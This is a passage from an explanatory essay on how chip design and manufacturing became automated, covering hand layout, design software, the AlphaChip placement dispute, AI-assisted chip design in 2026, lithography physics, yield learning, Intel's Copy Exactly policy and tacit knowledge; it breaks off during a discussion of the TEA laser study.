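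A chip is a piece of silicon with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and metal wires that connect them. A few transistors make a gate, which performs one simple operation, such as outputting a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Designers build everything else out of gates, including circuits that add and multiply.

### Drawing by hand

Intel's 4004 processor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. The Japanese company Busicom had asked Intel for a set of calculator chips, and Intel's Ted Hoff proposed a general-purpose processor instead. Federico Faggin led the detailed design. The team drew the transistors and wires by hand, hundreds of times larger than they would be on the chip. Technicians cut the outlines into sheets of red film, and Intel photographed these at a reduced size to make masks, the stencils for the chip's layers.

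Suppose one person can draw and check 20 transistors a day. The 4004 would take 115 working days. Intel's 80386 of 1985, with 275,000 transistors, would take 55 years. Large AI chips have reached 100 billion transistors, which would take 20 million years. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a designer can draw a memory cell once and copy it. Hiring more people would shorten the work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes. At one mistake per thousand transistors, the 4004 would have two or three and the AI chip would have 100 million.

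During the 1970s, designers still drew circuits themselves, but they began to store their drawings in computers. Programs could then check whether two wires were too close together, and simulators such as SPICE could calculate the voltages in a small circuit before anyone built it.

### Mead and Conway

Designers also had to know a lot about the factory, because each factory had its own long list of minimum widths and distances, which changed whenever it improved its process.

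Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox replaced these lists with a short set of rules in their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). The rules gave every distance as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), which depended on how finely the factory could work. A metal wire, for instance, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from the next one, so if λ was two micrometres, the narrowest wire was six micrometres wide. When a factory reduced λ to one micrometre, it could make the same design at half the size.

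A student could now design a chip without knowing how the factory worked, and factory staff could make it without knowing what it was for. In late 1979 Conway's group collected 82 designs over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, from people at about a dozen universities. The group combined the designs on shared wafers and returned chips to the designers in about a month.

The simple rules had to be loose enough for many factories, so the chips were bigger than an expert who knew one factory well could have made them. Later processes also stopped shrinking features evenly in every dimension, so factories went back to issuing their own rules, now in the thousands. By then software could check them all. Designers and factories remained separate, and many chip companies today own no factory.

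### From specification to factory

Modern chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and how much power it may use. Software has changed this step the least. Customers, engineers and managers still negotiate the specification.

Designers next choose the architecture, meaning the main parts of the chip and how they exchange data. From the 1980s, they increasingly simulated several architectures running typical programs before choosing one. The simulator measures each option, but people think of most of the options and decide which programs count as typical.

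Engineers then describe the logic. Until the mid-1980s they mostly drew diagrams of gates. Languages such as Verilog, introduced in 1984, let them write what the circuit should do at each tick of the chip's clock, so a 32-bit adder takes one line. At first they used these descriptions mainly for simulation, and somebody still had to work out the gates.

Synthesis programs took over that job. IBM used them internally in the early 1980s, and Synopsys began selling one to the rest of the industry later in the decade. Synthesis resembles compiling, but the program has to balance the circuit's speed against its size. The simplest 32-bit adder works like addition on paper, so a carry may have to pass through all 32 positions in turn. A faster adder works out the carries for groups of positions in advance, which takes more gates. The designer sets the targets for speed and area, and rewrites the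 description if the program misses them.

Placement and routing programs, which spread through the industry in the 1970s and 1980s, decide where the gates go and how the wires run between them. Even 100 parts in 100 positions have about 10^158 possible arrangements, so the programs can't try them all. One popular method, simulated annealing, dates from 1983. The program makes a random change, such as swapping two parts, and keeps it if the layout improves. If the layout gets worse, it keeps the change with probability

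e^(−increase in cost / temperature)

where the temperature is a number that the program gradually lowers. A change that raises the cost by 2 has a 37 percent chance of surviving at temperature 2, but only a 2 percent chance at temperature 0.5. Accepting some bad changes early on keeps the program from getting stuck in a mediocre layout. Designers no longer placed each gate, but they often still positioned the large blocks, such as memories, and repaired connections that were too slow.

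Verification goes on throughout the project. Simulation can't cover everything, since a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 10^22 years. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it sometimes divided wrongly, because a table in the chip lacked five entries. Intel took a $475 million charge to deal with the error, and afterwards used mathematical proof much more for arithmetic circuits. Engineers now spend their time deciding what to test or prove, and finding out why a test failed.

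The last step is called tape-out because designers once sent the finished layout to the factory on magnetic tape. Programs check the layout against the factory's rules and the timing targets, and then people decide whether to go ahead. They have good reason to be careful because a new set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars and the new chips take months to arrive.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

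In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could position a chip's large blocks, or macros, in under six hours. They said its layouts matched or beat those of human designers on all the main measures, including power, speed and area. Google later named the system AlphaChip and used it on its TPUs, the chips it uses to train and run AI models. This would be a bootstrapping loop, with one generation of AI chips helping to lay out the next.

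AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on a grid, and another program then arranges the small gates around them. Routing every wire to see how good the layout is would take too long during training, so the system learns from a quick estimate, the proxy cost. With the weights in Google's published example, this is

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

where each term is a scaled score and lower is better. The *Nature* paper compared the final layouts with those of Google's engineers and of RePlAce, an academic program. According to the 2020 preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the engineers had worked on theirs for several weeks, guided by feedback from a commercial tool.

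A second group at Google soon questioned the result, finding that well-made simulated annealing did better, though an internal committee decided that the group's data did not support its conclusions. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and three colleagues published outside tests that also favoured older methods. Igor Markov, who had worked on the second Google group's paper, drew on both studies in a broader critique that alleged cherry-picking and misreporting in the *Nature* paper.

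Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, denied misconduct and said that *Nature* had investigated and found in their favour. The journal published an addendum in September 2024. The three researchers' main objection to the outside tests was that Cheng's group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip first practises on other chips. They compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also said the group had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped the training too early, and chosen test chips made with outdated technology.

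These objections were reasonable, and Cheng's group reran the tests to address them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, an update to Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023). They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, gathered experience with about ten times as many processes as before, allowed twice the suggested training, and added modern test designs. On Google's own public example, their AlphaChip runs got a better proxy cost than the one Google published, so they were probably running it properly.

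Simulated annealing still produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases and a better proxy cost in six. AlphaChip did better in six of nine on total timing violations, which measure how late signals arrive. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight cases. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases, taking less than 12 hours per design.

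The results for one processor, BlackParrot, suggest part of the reason:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33 metres | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 29 metres | 896 CPU-hours |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 26 metres | – |
| Commercial tool | 1.02 | 23 metres | 2.6 CPU-hours |

AlphaChip's layout scores clearly better than the human expert's on the proxy cost. But the expert's layout needed 22 percent less wire, and its signals were late by much less in total. The wire-length term makes up only about 7 percent of AlphaChip's proxy cost in this design, so the system could gain more by improving density and congestion. The evaluator was rewarding the wrong things, so a better optimiser would not have fixed this.

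Goldie and colleagues also complained that Cadence's commercial tool was closed software, released years after their method. That may excuse losing to Cadence, but not losing to simulated annealing, which is much older than AlphaChip. Their best evidence is that Google kept using the system. Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to manufacture in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and the chipmaker MediaTek has said it extended the method for its own chips. In a blind study inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing that comparison in full.

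Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Google's researchers are defending their own work, Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, and Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported that some of the code and data behind the *Nature* paper were still unavailable, so outsiders can't repeat the original comparison.

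AlphaChip seems to make layouts good enough for real chips. The public evidence doesn't show that it beats the best alternatives, and the evidence from public designs suggests it does worse. It may do better on TPUs, since Google can train it on earlier TPU blocks that nobody else has.

### How often does the first chip work?

The best-known figures on verification come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, runs every two years with the Wilson Research Group. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* covers 604 people, 320 who worked on ordinary chips and 284 who worked on FPGAs, which users can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

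First-silicon success means the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 5 percent of respondents working on ordinary chips reported it, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The 5 percent would be 16 people if all 320 answered the question.

The fall is probably too large to be chance, but the mix of projects may have changed. Many respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that a sample provider has recruited participants since 2024, whereas earlier surveys used industry lists, so comparisons with those years are unreliable. However, Siemens EDA's 2024 report still describes sampling from industry lists. The company also benefits if chipmakers worry about verification,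 but Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who runs the survey, says it doesn't establish why success has fallen.

Foster suggests the reason is that chips now fail in more ways. Logic errors still cause many failures, but respondents also report problems with firmware (the software built into the chip), security, power and timing. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can fail when its parts interact, even if every block is correct and every formal proof passes. Different teams may have checked the parts separately, without anyone writing down what each team assumed about the others.

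Automating the earlier steps probably contributed to this. Synthesis and placement programs let a small team design a much larger chip, which has more interactions to check. According to SemiWiki, an earlier edition of the survey found that processor projects had about five verification engineers for every designer. Debugging took 47 percent of verification time.

AI is now common in chip verification but rarely used throughout it. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of the 2026 respondents said they used AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, mostly for debugging, writing tests and measuring test coverage. Only 9 percent said it was broadly integrated across their verification. The survey also counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the larger figure doesn't show how many respondents use AI agents. The main obstacles were fitting AI into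 existing tools, poor data and lack of trust, rather than cost.

### AI agents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI began testing its first chip, Jalapeño, which is meant for running finished AI models rather than training new ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas.

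OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes how the company's models improved the chip's arithmetic circuits. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). The work started in early 2025 with GPT-4o, which was already an old model by the time the chip was running. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15 percent without becoming slower. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced gate area by about 13 percent in the unit that handles lists of numbers and about 10 percent in the unit that multiplies matrices. Engineers confirmed the improvements on the manufactured chip.

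For AMD's next chips, OpenAI's models also rewrote descriptions that synthesis programs turn into gates. In important blocks of AMD's leading graphics processor, they improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent. OpenAI says this took less than five months, when such progress would normally take about a year. The gain in blocks of a future AMD central processor was below 10 percent.

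The 14 percent is the best result for a single block, so the whole chip shrinks by less. If a block takes up a tenth of a chip and shrinks by 14 percent, the chip shrinks by 1.4 percent. This is still stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because AMD's engineers had already optimised these designs heavily and a company has little reason to put a change into a commercial chip unless it works.

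Arithmetic circuits suit AI for much the same reason that short sorting routines suited AlphaDev. A multiplier has an exact specification, programs can measure its area and speed within hours, and other tools can often prove that two circuits give the same results. An AI system can therefore try many versions without a person judging each one. It is much harder to test whether a chip has the right amount of memory for the AI models of three years from now.

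It is less clear how much AI sped up the whole project. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives nine months from initial design to tape-out and credits AI with shortening the design, measurement and verification cycles. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, measured from when OpenAI hired the first team member. Both are fast for a new chip. But Broadcom's help and the team's experience must also have saved time, and nobody has designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

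People set the specification for Jalapeño. OpenAI's team started by asking what hardware they would build if its main job were to run language models, especially for AI agents that respond to users. AMD likewise decided what its processors were for, and it chose which of the AI's proposed changes to use. It put some into a chip it had recently sent to manufacture and saved others for later versions. OpenAI presumably also approved sending Jalapeño to manufacture, since it was paying for the chip.

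OpenAI has also tested whether a model can design a whole processor core from a specification, using RISC-V, a free public standard for processor instructions. This covers far more of the design process than improving a multiplier, but people wrote the standard. In October 2026, Uko's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* reported plans for a model that would operate the design programs itself. Engineers now spend much of their time running those programs, reading the results and adjusting the settings. If the model works well, they could hand over most of this work and still decide what to build and when to send the design to the factory.

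## Why does chip manufacturing still need so many engineers?

Chip manufacturing still needs many engineers because each new generation of chips raises physical problems that nobody has solved, and a factory's thousands of steps affect one another in ways people can't fully predict. Computers now correct the patterns, control the machines and do much of the inspection, but people still develop the light sources, mirrors and chemicals, work out why chips fail, and install and service the machines.

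Once a company approves a design, a factory prints it by lithography. The factory coats a wafer (a thin disc of silicon that will hold many chips) with resist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A machine called a scanner shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, and its lenses or mirrors project a smaller image of the pattern onto the resist. A liquid then washes away the parts of the resist that the light has changed or, with some resists, the parts it hasn't. The remaining resist protects what lies under it while other machines etch the bare areas or add material to them. The factory then strips off the resist and repeats the process for the next layer, which has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

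### How fine a line can light print?

Light spreads out as it passes the edges of a pattern, which limits how sharp the image can be. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced scanners, and ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* gives the formula for the smallest feature they can print:

feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the angle of the light, and cannot go below 0.25. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a feature size of 8 nanometres for the newest machines, which implies a k1 of about 0.33.

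| Scanner | Wavelength | Aperture | Feature size at k1 = 0.33 | Limit at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet | 193 nm | 1.35 | 47 nm | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13.5 nm | 10 nm |
| Newer EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 6 nm |

Deep ultraviolet machines reach an aperture of 1.35 only because the light passes through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water the aperture can't exceed 1, and the limit would be 48 nanometres. Factories can pack lines more closely than the table suggests by splitting one layer between several masks, but that adds steps. (The "2 nanometres" in the name of a current manufacturing process is a label. Nothing on the chip has to be that size.)

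*The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues) reports that feature sizes have shrunk about a hundredfold in 35 years. Over successive types of machine, the wavelength fell from 436 to 13.5 nanometres, a factor of 32, so larger numerical apertures and a lower process factor, k1, contributed about another factor of three. The wavelength is also the hardest of the three to change because, as ASML explains, a new wavelength requires new light sources, optics, resists and processes.

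### Chips that help to print chips

A pattern smaller than the wavelength of the light doesn't print as drawn. Corners come out rounded, lines come out short, and the width of a line depends on its neighbours. Engineers therefore distort the mask in advance so the errors cancel, much as Maudslay tilted a bar to cancel the error in his guide screw. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* calls this optical proximity correction.

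A program simulates how the mask will print, compares the result with the design, moves the edges of the shapes a little and tries again. If a line should be 100 nanometres long and the simulation gives 90, the program might lengthen it by 10. The next simulation might give 97, so the program adds a little more. It can't treat each line separately, because lengthening one may distort how its neighbours print.

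NVIDIA (2024) estimates that this correction takes 30 million processor-hours or more for a typical set of masks, which is about a month of computing on 40,000 processors. The factory also has to redo the correction after many changes to the manufacturing process, so slow computing delays the engineers developing the process.

NVIDIA sells software that does this job on its graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. It tested the software with Synopsys and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The calculations ran 45 times as fast for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for masks with only horizontal and vertical edges. At 45 times the speed, the month of calculation would take 17 hours.

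In production, the gain looks much smaller. NVIDIA (2026) reports that TSMC gets a 20 to 50 percent improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time at the same cost of ownership. Both claims can be true, because graphics systems cost far more than ordinary ones, so the same budget buys fewer of them. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what TSMC has gained, since NVIDIA has no reason to understate it.

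NVIDIA has also added an AI model that proposes a nearly finished mask, which doubles the speed again. Conventional physics programs then derive the final mask, so the main harm from a poor proposal should be lost time. But these programs depend on a model of the optics and the resist, which engineers have to calibrate against wafers they have printed.

Computers control the next steps too. A mask writer draws the corrected pattern with electron beams. In the scanner, light warms the optics by thousandths of a degree, which distorts the image enough to ruin chips. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, thousands of small actuators move the lenses or mirrors to correct this. Current deep ultraviolet machines also use 4,000 tiny mirrors to shape the scanner's light instantly, which people once did by inserting an optical part by hand.

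Today's chips calculate the masks for the next ones and control the machines that print them. Much of the computing in this bootstrapping loop now runs without people.

### Light, mirrors and resist

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Most materials absorb this light, including glass and air, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror still absorbs about 30 percent of the light that reaches it, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors. Raising each mirror's reflectivity from 70 to 71 percent would deliver about 15 percent more light to the wafer, so a small improvement by the mirror makers can save the light-source engineers a lot of work.

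The German company ZEISS makes the optics. Each mirror has more than 100 layers, and the largest mirrors are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres, less than the width of an atom. To polish a mirror this precisely, people need to measure it just as precisely. They can use an interferometer, which compares light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam, but a fault in the reference looks like a fault in the mirror. Whitworth had the same problem with metal plates, because two plates can fit each other without being flat. A machine can remove an error once somebody has found it, but people had to devise a measurement they could trust.

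Resist has a different problem, caused by the small number of photons, or particles of light, that reach it. If a factory exposes the resist to 30 millijoules of EUV light per square centimetre, a square 10 nanometres on a side receives about 2,000 photons. They arrive at random, so the number typically varies by its square root, about 45, or 2 percent. A deep ultraviolet photon carries a fourteenth as much energy, so the same dose would contain 14 times as many photons and vary by only 0.6 percent. The real variation is larger because the resist doesn't absorb every photon.

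Too much variation makes lines ragged and sometimes breaks a wire or blocks a hole. Quadrupling the dose halves the variation, but the exposure takes about four times as long. Chemists want a resist that absorbs more light, forms sharp edges and survives etching, but improving one of these properties often makes another worse.

Researchers at a centre described in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EUV Lithography Science* have studied EUV imaging and resists for more than 20 years. Their 2001 instrument could resolve lines of about 34 nanometres. Simulation now helps researchers choose materials, and NVIDIA says its software makes TSMC's chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average, but people still have to make the promising materials and test them on a wafer.

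### Five thousand steps

Making an advanced chip takes about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. With so many steps, even a small fault rate at each one can greatly reduce the yield, which is the share of finished chips that work. If each step leaves 99.99 percent of the chips unharmed, about 61 percent survive all 5,000, but fewer than 1 percent survive if that rate falls to 99.9 percent.

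A new process usually starts with a poor yield, which engineers raise by finding and removing the causes of defects, a practice the industry calls yield learning. A final test may show that a wire is broken, but the fault may have occurred thousands of steps earlier. A particle may have fallen from a worn part, or two steps that were each within their limits may have combined to break the wire.

To find the cause of a defect, engineers inspect wafers between steps, check which machines the bad wafers passed through, and then run test wafers to see whether a suspected cause produces the defect. Computers are good at searching the records for patterns, but it is harder to decide which patterns are worth an experiment or to think of a cause that no sensor measures.

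### "Copy Exactly!"

Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy is good evidence that even the engineers who ran a process could not tell which of its details mattered. Intel developed each new process in one factory and then moved it to others, where engineers used to try to improve it. In one generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and its yields took about a year to match the original factory's. For the next generation, in the 1990s, Intel told its engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them.

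In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalls introducing the policy of that name at a meeting of 21 people. When someone asked whether they could vote on it, the executive agreed but claimed 22 votes. Many engineers disliked the policy because they wanted to adjust their own factories.

Intel was this strict because air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had turned out to affect the chips, and the length of a cooling hose had once had catastrophic effects. Intel rejected even a pump with fewer bends in its pipe that kept the pressure the same, because the pressure might behave differently while it was rising or falling, or as the pump aged.

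Nobody at either factory knew which details mattered, so engineers could not copy only those, and better instructions would not have helped. Unlike a compiler, a factory has no complete description to copy.

Copying also made faults easier to find. If two factories differ in 20 ways, engineers have 20 possible causes to test, plus 190 pairs that might act together, compared with two causes and one pair if the factories differ in only two ways. When a new Intel factory had a subtle problem with its metal wires, engineers had only two possible causes to check. Within a week, they found that somebody had made a typing error in a recipe, the list of settings for a machine.

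The policy eventually covered paint and floor tiles, which can hardly affect a transistor. Some of the copying was presumably for discipline, since a rule without exceptions is easier to enforce. So the policy shows only that people couldn't reliably list the details that mattered, not that every detail did. Intel didn't use the rule when developing a new process, because engineers had to experiment. Once factories matched, Intel introduced improvements at all of them together.

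TSMC now runs its large factories with the same recipes, machine settings and measurements, so engineers can find a fix for low yield at one factory and apply it at the others. According to Tom's Hardware, this system is probably similar to Intel's.

### Eighteen times the research

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

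*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates the number of chip researchers from research spending rather than a headcount. According to an earlier version, the paper adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, it uses patents to estimate how much of the research concerned chips. It then divides the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of "effective researchers", or how many people the money could have hired if it had paid for nothing else.

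In Clancy's example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry spends $20 million when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000. Both sums count as 1,000 effective researchers, but if half the money goes on equipment, the industry employs only 500. The factor of 18 therefore includes the rising cost of machines as well as staff. It also includes chip design, so it doesn't show how many engineers the factories needed.

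The increase ranges from 8 to 352 times, depending on which companies are included. Counting only Intel gives 347, but Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

The blog Nintil repeated the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment makers, which don't design chips. The number of effective researchers still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. This is the most useful figure for manufacturing, but the rise may partly reflect TSMC's growth from a young company and the work it took over from other chipmakers.

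In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip has more than 30 million times its original density, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first did. It isn't surprising that this takes more researchers. DeLong is right that research looks far more productive when measured by absolute gain. But customers and chipmakers plan around doublings, and each doubling has certainly needed more research.

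Other objections concern what to measure. One, which Clancy reports, is that transistor numbers leave out progress in energy efficiency. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that American firms now produce more patents per unit of research input. This doesn't contradict the estimate for chips, because their study covers the whole economy and patents vary in importance. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If we adjusted for this by halving the growth rate of research effort, which Bloom and colleagues call extreme, the factor would still be about four.

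Research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor numbers doubled about 21 times, so output doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a similar ratio for computer hardware, or about three when it counts only human labour, to argue that progress could accelerate if AI systems did the research. The ratio comes from decades when people also had time to build and test each new process.

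### Four months in the factory

The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus says a wafer typically takes 120 days to pass through a 2-nanometre factory (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Rapidus aims to do it in 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders. It benefits from making its rivals look slow, and it doesn't plan to start mass production until 2027.

At 120 days for 5,000 steps, each step takes about 35 minutes on average, and much of that is waiting. Wafers travel in batches of 25, but a scanner prints them one at a time. If each takes a minute, the first wafer waits 24 minutes for the last before the batch can move on. Rapidus wants to process wafers one at a time at every step. Tom's Hardware notes that this uses the machines less efficiently, and TSMC doesn't seem to be planning it.

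The 120 days are therefore partly an economic choice, because chipmakers accept the queues to keep expensive machines busy. If Rapidus reaches its 15-day target, the physical work takes at most 15 days, at least in its own process. That time is harder to reduce, since a faster computer doesn't make a layer grow or resist bake more quickly.

Waiting for finished chips slows yield learning. If engineers had to wait for them to judge each repair, they could complete three rounds a year at 120 days per round, seven at 50 days and 24 at 15 days. In practice they learn faster than this because they run several experiments at once and test unfinished wafers. An AI system might learn more from each experiment, but it would still have to wait for the wafer to be processed.

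According to Forethought, AI will probably take over chip research later than AI software research, partly because chip research needs physical experiments. Another reason is that experienced researchers pass much of the specialised knowledge on to their apprentices, so there is less written material for training an AI system. Even after a discovery, it takes many months to put the new technology into factories and print a stock of chips.

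### AI in the factory

TSMC already uses AI for some of its engineers' work. At its 2026 technology symposium, the company said it uses generative AI to find better machine settings, and other AI systems to decide when a machine's chamber needs cleaning. NVIDIA says TSMC also condenses hundreds of thousands of process measurements into inputs for machine-learning models, which reduce variation in its processes. Another system finds defects in images and requires less relabelling when the process or type of defect changes.

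These systems mainly automate measurement, adjustment and part of the diagnosis. The announcements are also marketing, and they don't include how much yield improved or how many hours engineers saved.

AI helps TSMC compare and tune the settings of new machines, which has cut the time needed to check a machine and bring it into full production by more than 20 percent. But according to Tom's Hardware, TSMC now builds or converts nine factory phases a year, up from an average of four. If every phase has the same number of machines and the labour per machine also falls by 20 percent, the total labour for this work still rises by 80 percent.

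TSMC also increased its research and development spending by 21 percent in 2025, to NT$246 billion, and spent at a slightly higher monthly rate in early 2026. Some of the money pays for equipment and higher salaries, so the increase doesn't show how many engineers TSMC added. TSMC does part of the research in individual factories, where it focuses on improving the manufacturing process.

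## Why did some steps resist automation?

Some steps resisted automation because nobody understood them well enough to write rules for a machine, and others because people were cheaper. These reasons usually delay automation rather than prevent it. People have chosen the goals and approved the results in every loop so far, mostly because they want to make those decisions, and they may continue to want that.

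The table shows who did each step in 2026 when someone wanted a better version of the tool, not just another copy. "Automated" means machines normally do the step and people handle exceptions. "Shared" means people still do a substantial part of it.

| Step | Machine tools | Compilers | Chip design | Chip manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | human | human | human | human |
| Propose a change | human | shared | shared | shared |
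| Build it | shared | automated | automated | shared |
| Measure it | shared | automated | shared | shared |
| Diagnose failures | human | shared | shared | shared |
| Approve the result | human | human | human | human |

Some of these marks are debatable. "Building" a chip design here means turning a description of the logic into a layout, and engineers still place some of the large blocks themselves. A script can accept an exact copy of a compiler, but maintainers decide whether to add a new optimisation. The table also doesn't show how much work each step takes. A few people can choose the goal for a chip that hundreds of others then design and debug.

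Compilers are the most automated of the four, probably because they consist entirely of information. They need no physical assembly or cooling, and a computer can test one thousands of times overnight. But that doesn't explain why the top and bottom rows are the same in every column.

### Skills that machines took over

Machines now do several steps in these loops that once seemed to depend on skilled people. Until the 1770s, craftsmen marked the scales on scientific instruments by hand. According to the Science Museum Group's *Circular instrument dividing engine*, machines called dividing engines had made this handwork obsolete by the 1850s, about 80 years after Ramsden built his.

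The change took that long partly because Ramsden's engine suited only small instruments. *An Account of a Method of Dividing Astronomical and Other Instruments* (Troughton, 1809) describes how London makers still divided large astronomical circles. They marked dots with compasses, examined them under microscopes and pushed about two thirds of them into place with a fine point. Troughton found this "tedious in the extreme". His own method used a small roller that ran around the edge of the circle, but he trusted it only over short distances, because over longer ones it could be wrong by half a minute of arc. He still needed microscopes and a good eye for the rest.

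Turning metal also took great skill until about 1800, when lathes with slides to guide the tool began to spread. Grace's Guide says the idea required no great ingenuity, and that makers succeeded by building the lathes accurately enough. The maker's skill in building the lathe then replaced some of the skill its user had needed.

Circuit layout changed faster. The 4004's designers drew its transistors by hand, but software now generates layouts that the Computer History Museum describes as more complex than a street map of the United States.

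Programmers had better reasons to think their skill was safe from automation. John Backus led the IBM team that wrote the compiler for FORTRAN, an early programming language for scientists. He recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programmers in 1954 believed nobody could automate the writing of efficient machine code. Existing systems that made programming easier also made the computer run five to ten times slower. Programs spent most of their running time on routines for arithmetic with fractions, which the hardware couldn't do directly, so other inefficiencies were hard to notice. IBM's new 704 computer had hardware that did this arithmetic about ten times as fast. If a program had spent ten seconds on arithmetic and one second on wasted steps, the waste would now take up half the running time.

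The FORTRAN team had to turn programmers' tricks into rules. Suppose a program works through a table of numbers stored column by column. The obvious way to find each entry involves multiplying the column number by the length of a column. A good programmer would notice that the next entry is always a fixed distance further on, and just add that distance. The compiler couldn't recognise every such case, so the team had it use addition when a DO statement, one of FORTRAN's standard loops, controlled the row and column numbers.

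The compiler took more than two years to build, instead of the six months the team kept predicting. Its output startled programmers. The compiler rearranged calculations in ways that Backus and his colleagues would not have thought of. Backus and Heising (1964) reported that the compiled programs usually compared well with hand-written ones, as long as users wrote their loops with DO statements.

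### Knowledge that people can't write down

Programmers could explain the addition trick if asked. In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that much human skill is different, because "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that people have but can't fully explain is called tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps their balance without knowing how. Medical students can read about the symptoms of a disease, but they need practice at the bedside to recognise it.

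Polanyi accepted that researchers can study a skill and identify some of its movements. But he argued that people had the skill before anyone studied it, and that a learner would still have to find the knack of combining the movements.

This claim is about how people know things, and a machine may be able to get the same result in another way. Ramsden's engine marked accurate scales without imitating a steady hand, and the FORTRAN compiler produced efficient machine code without reproducing a programmer's reasoning.

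In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found good evidence that tacit knowledge can slow the spread of a technology. He studied attempts to build the TEA laser, which sends a very short electrical pulse through gas at atmospheric pressure. The current must spread evenly through the gas without forming an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in 1970, and the next year Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning others that had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with them.

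Secrecy caused some of the difficulty. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proved a group had built the laser but never gave enough detail for anyone else to build one. The British universities saw one another as competitors, so they answered questions but volunteered little.

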